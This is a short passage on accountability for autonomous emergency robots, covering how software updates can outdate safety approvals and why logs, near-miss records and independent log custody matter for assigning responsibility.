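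Software updates can leave a robot's approval out of date without anyone noticing. If the fire service approved the robot in January and the company changes the signal routine in March, the approval no longer covers what the robot does. Someone has to decide whether each update needs new tests, and the robot's log should show which version was running. The organisation should also record near misses, such as a robot blocking a corridor for a few seconds without harming anyone, because after three near misses it can no longer claim that the fourth was unforeseeable.

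Logs should record what the robot detected, which options its software compared and why it chose one. A log of only the chosen route would show that the robot went to the landing, but not whether it misjudged the width or never checked it. Someone other than the robot's maker and the operator's superior should hold a copy, since both may benefit if the operator takes the blame.

Sometimes nobody could have stopped the robot. If it had no link until it reached the landing, the operator couldn't have kept it from going there. The record should then show who allowed the robot to work out of contact and what that person knew about how it would look for a signal.
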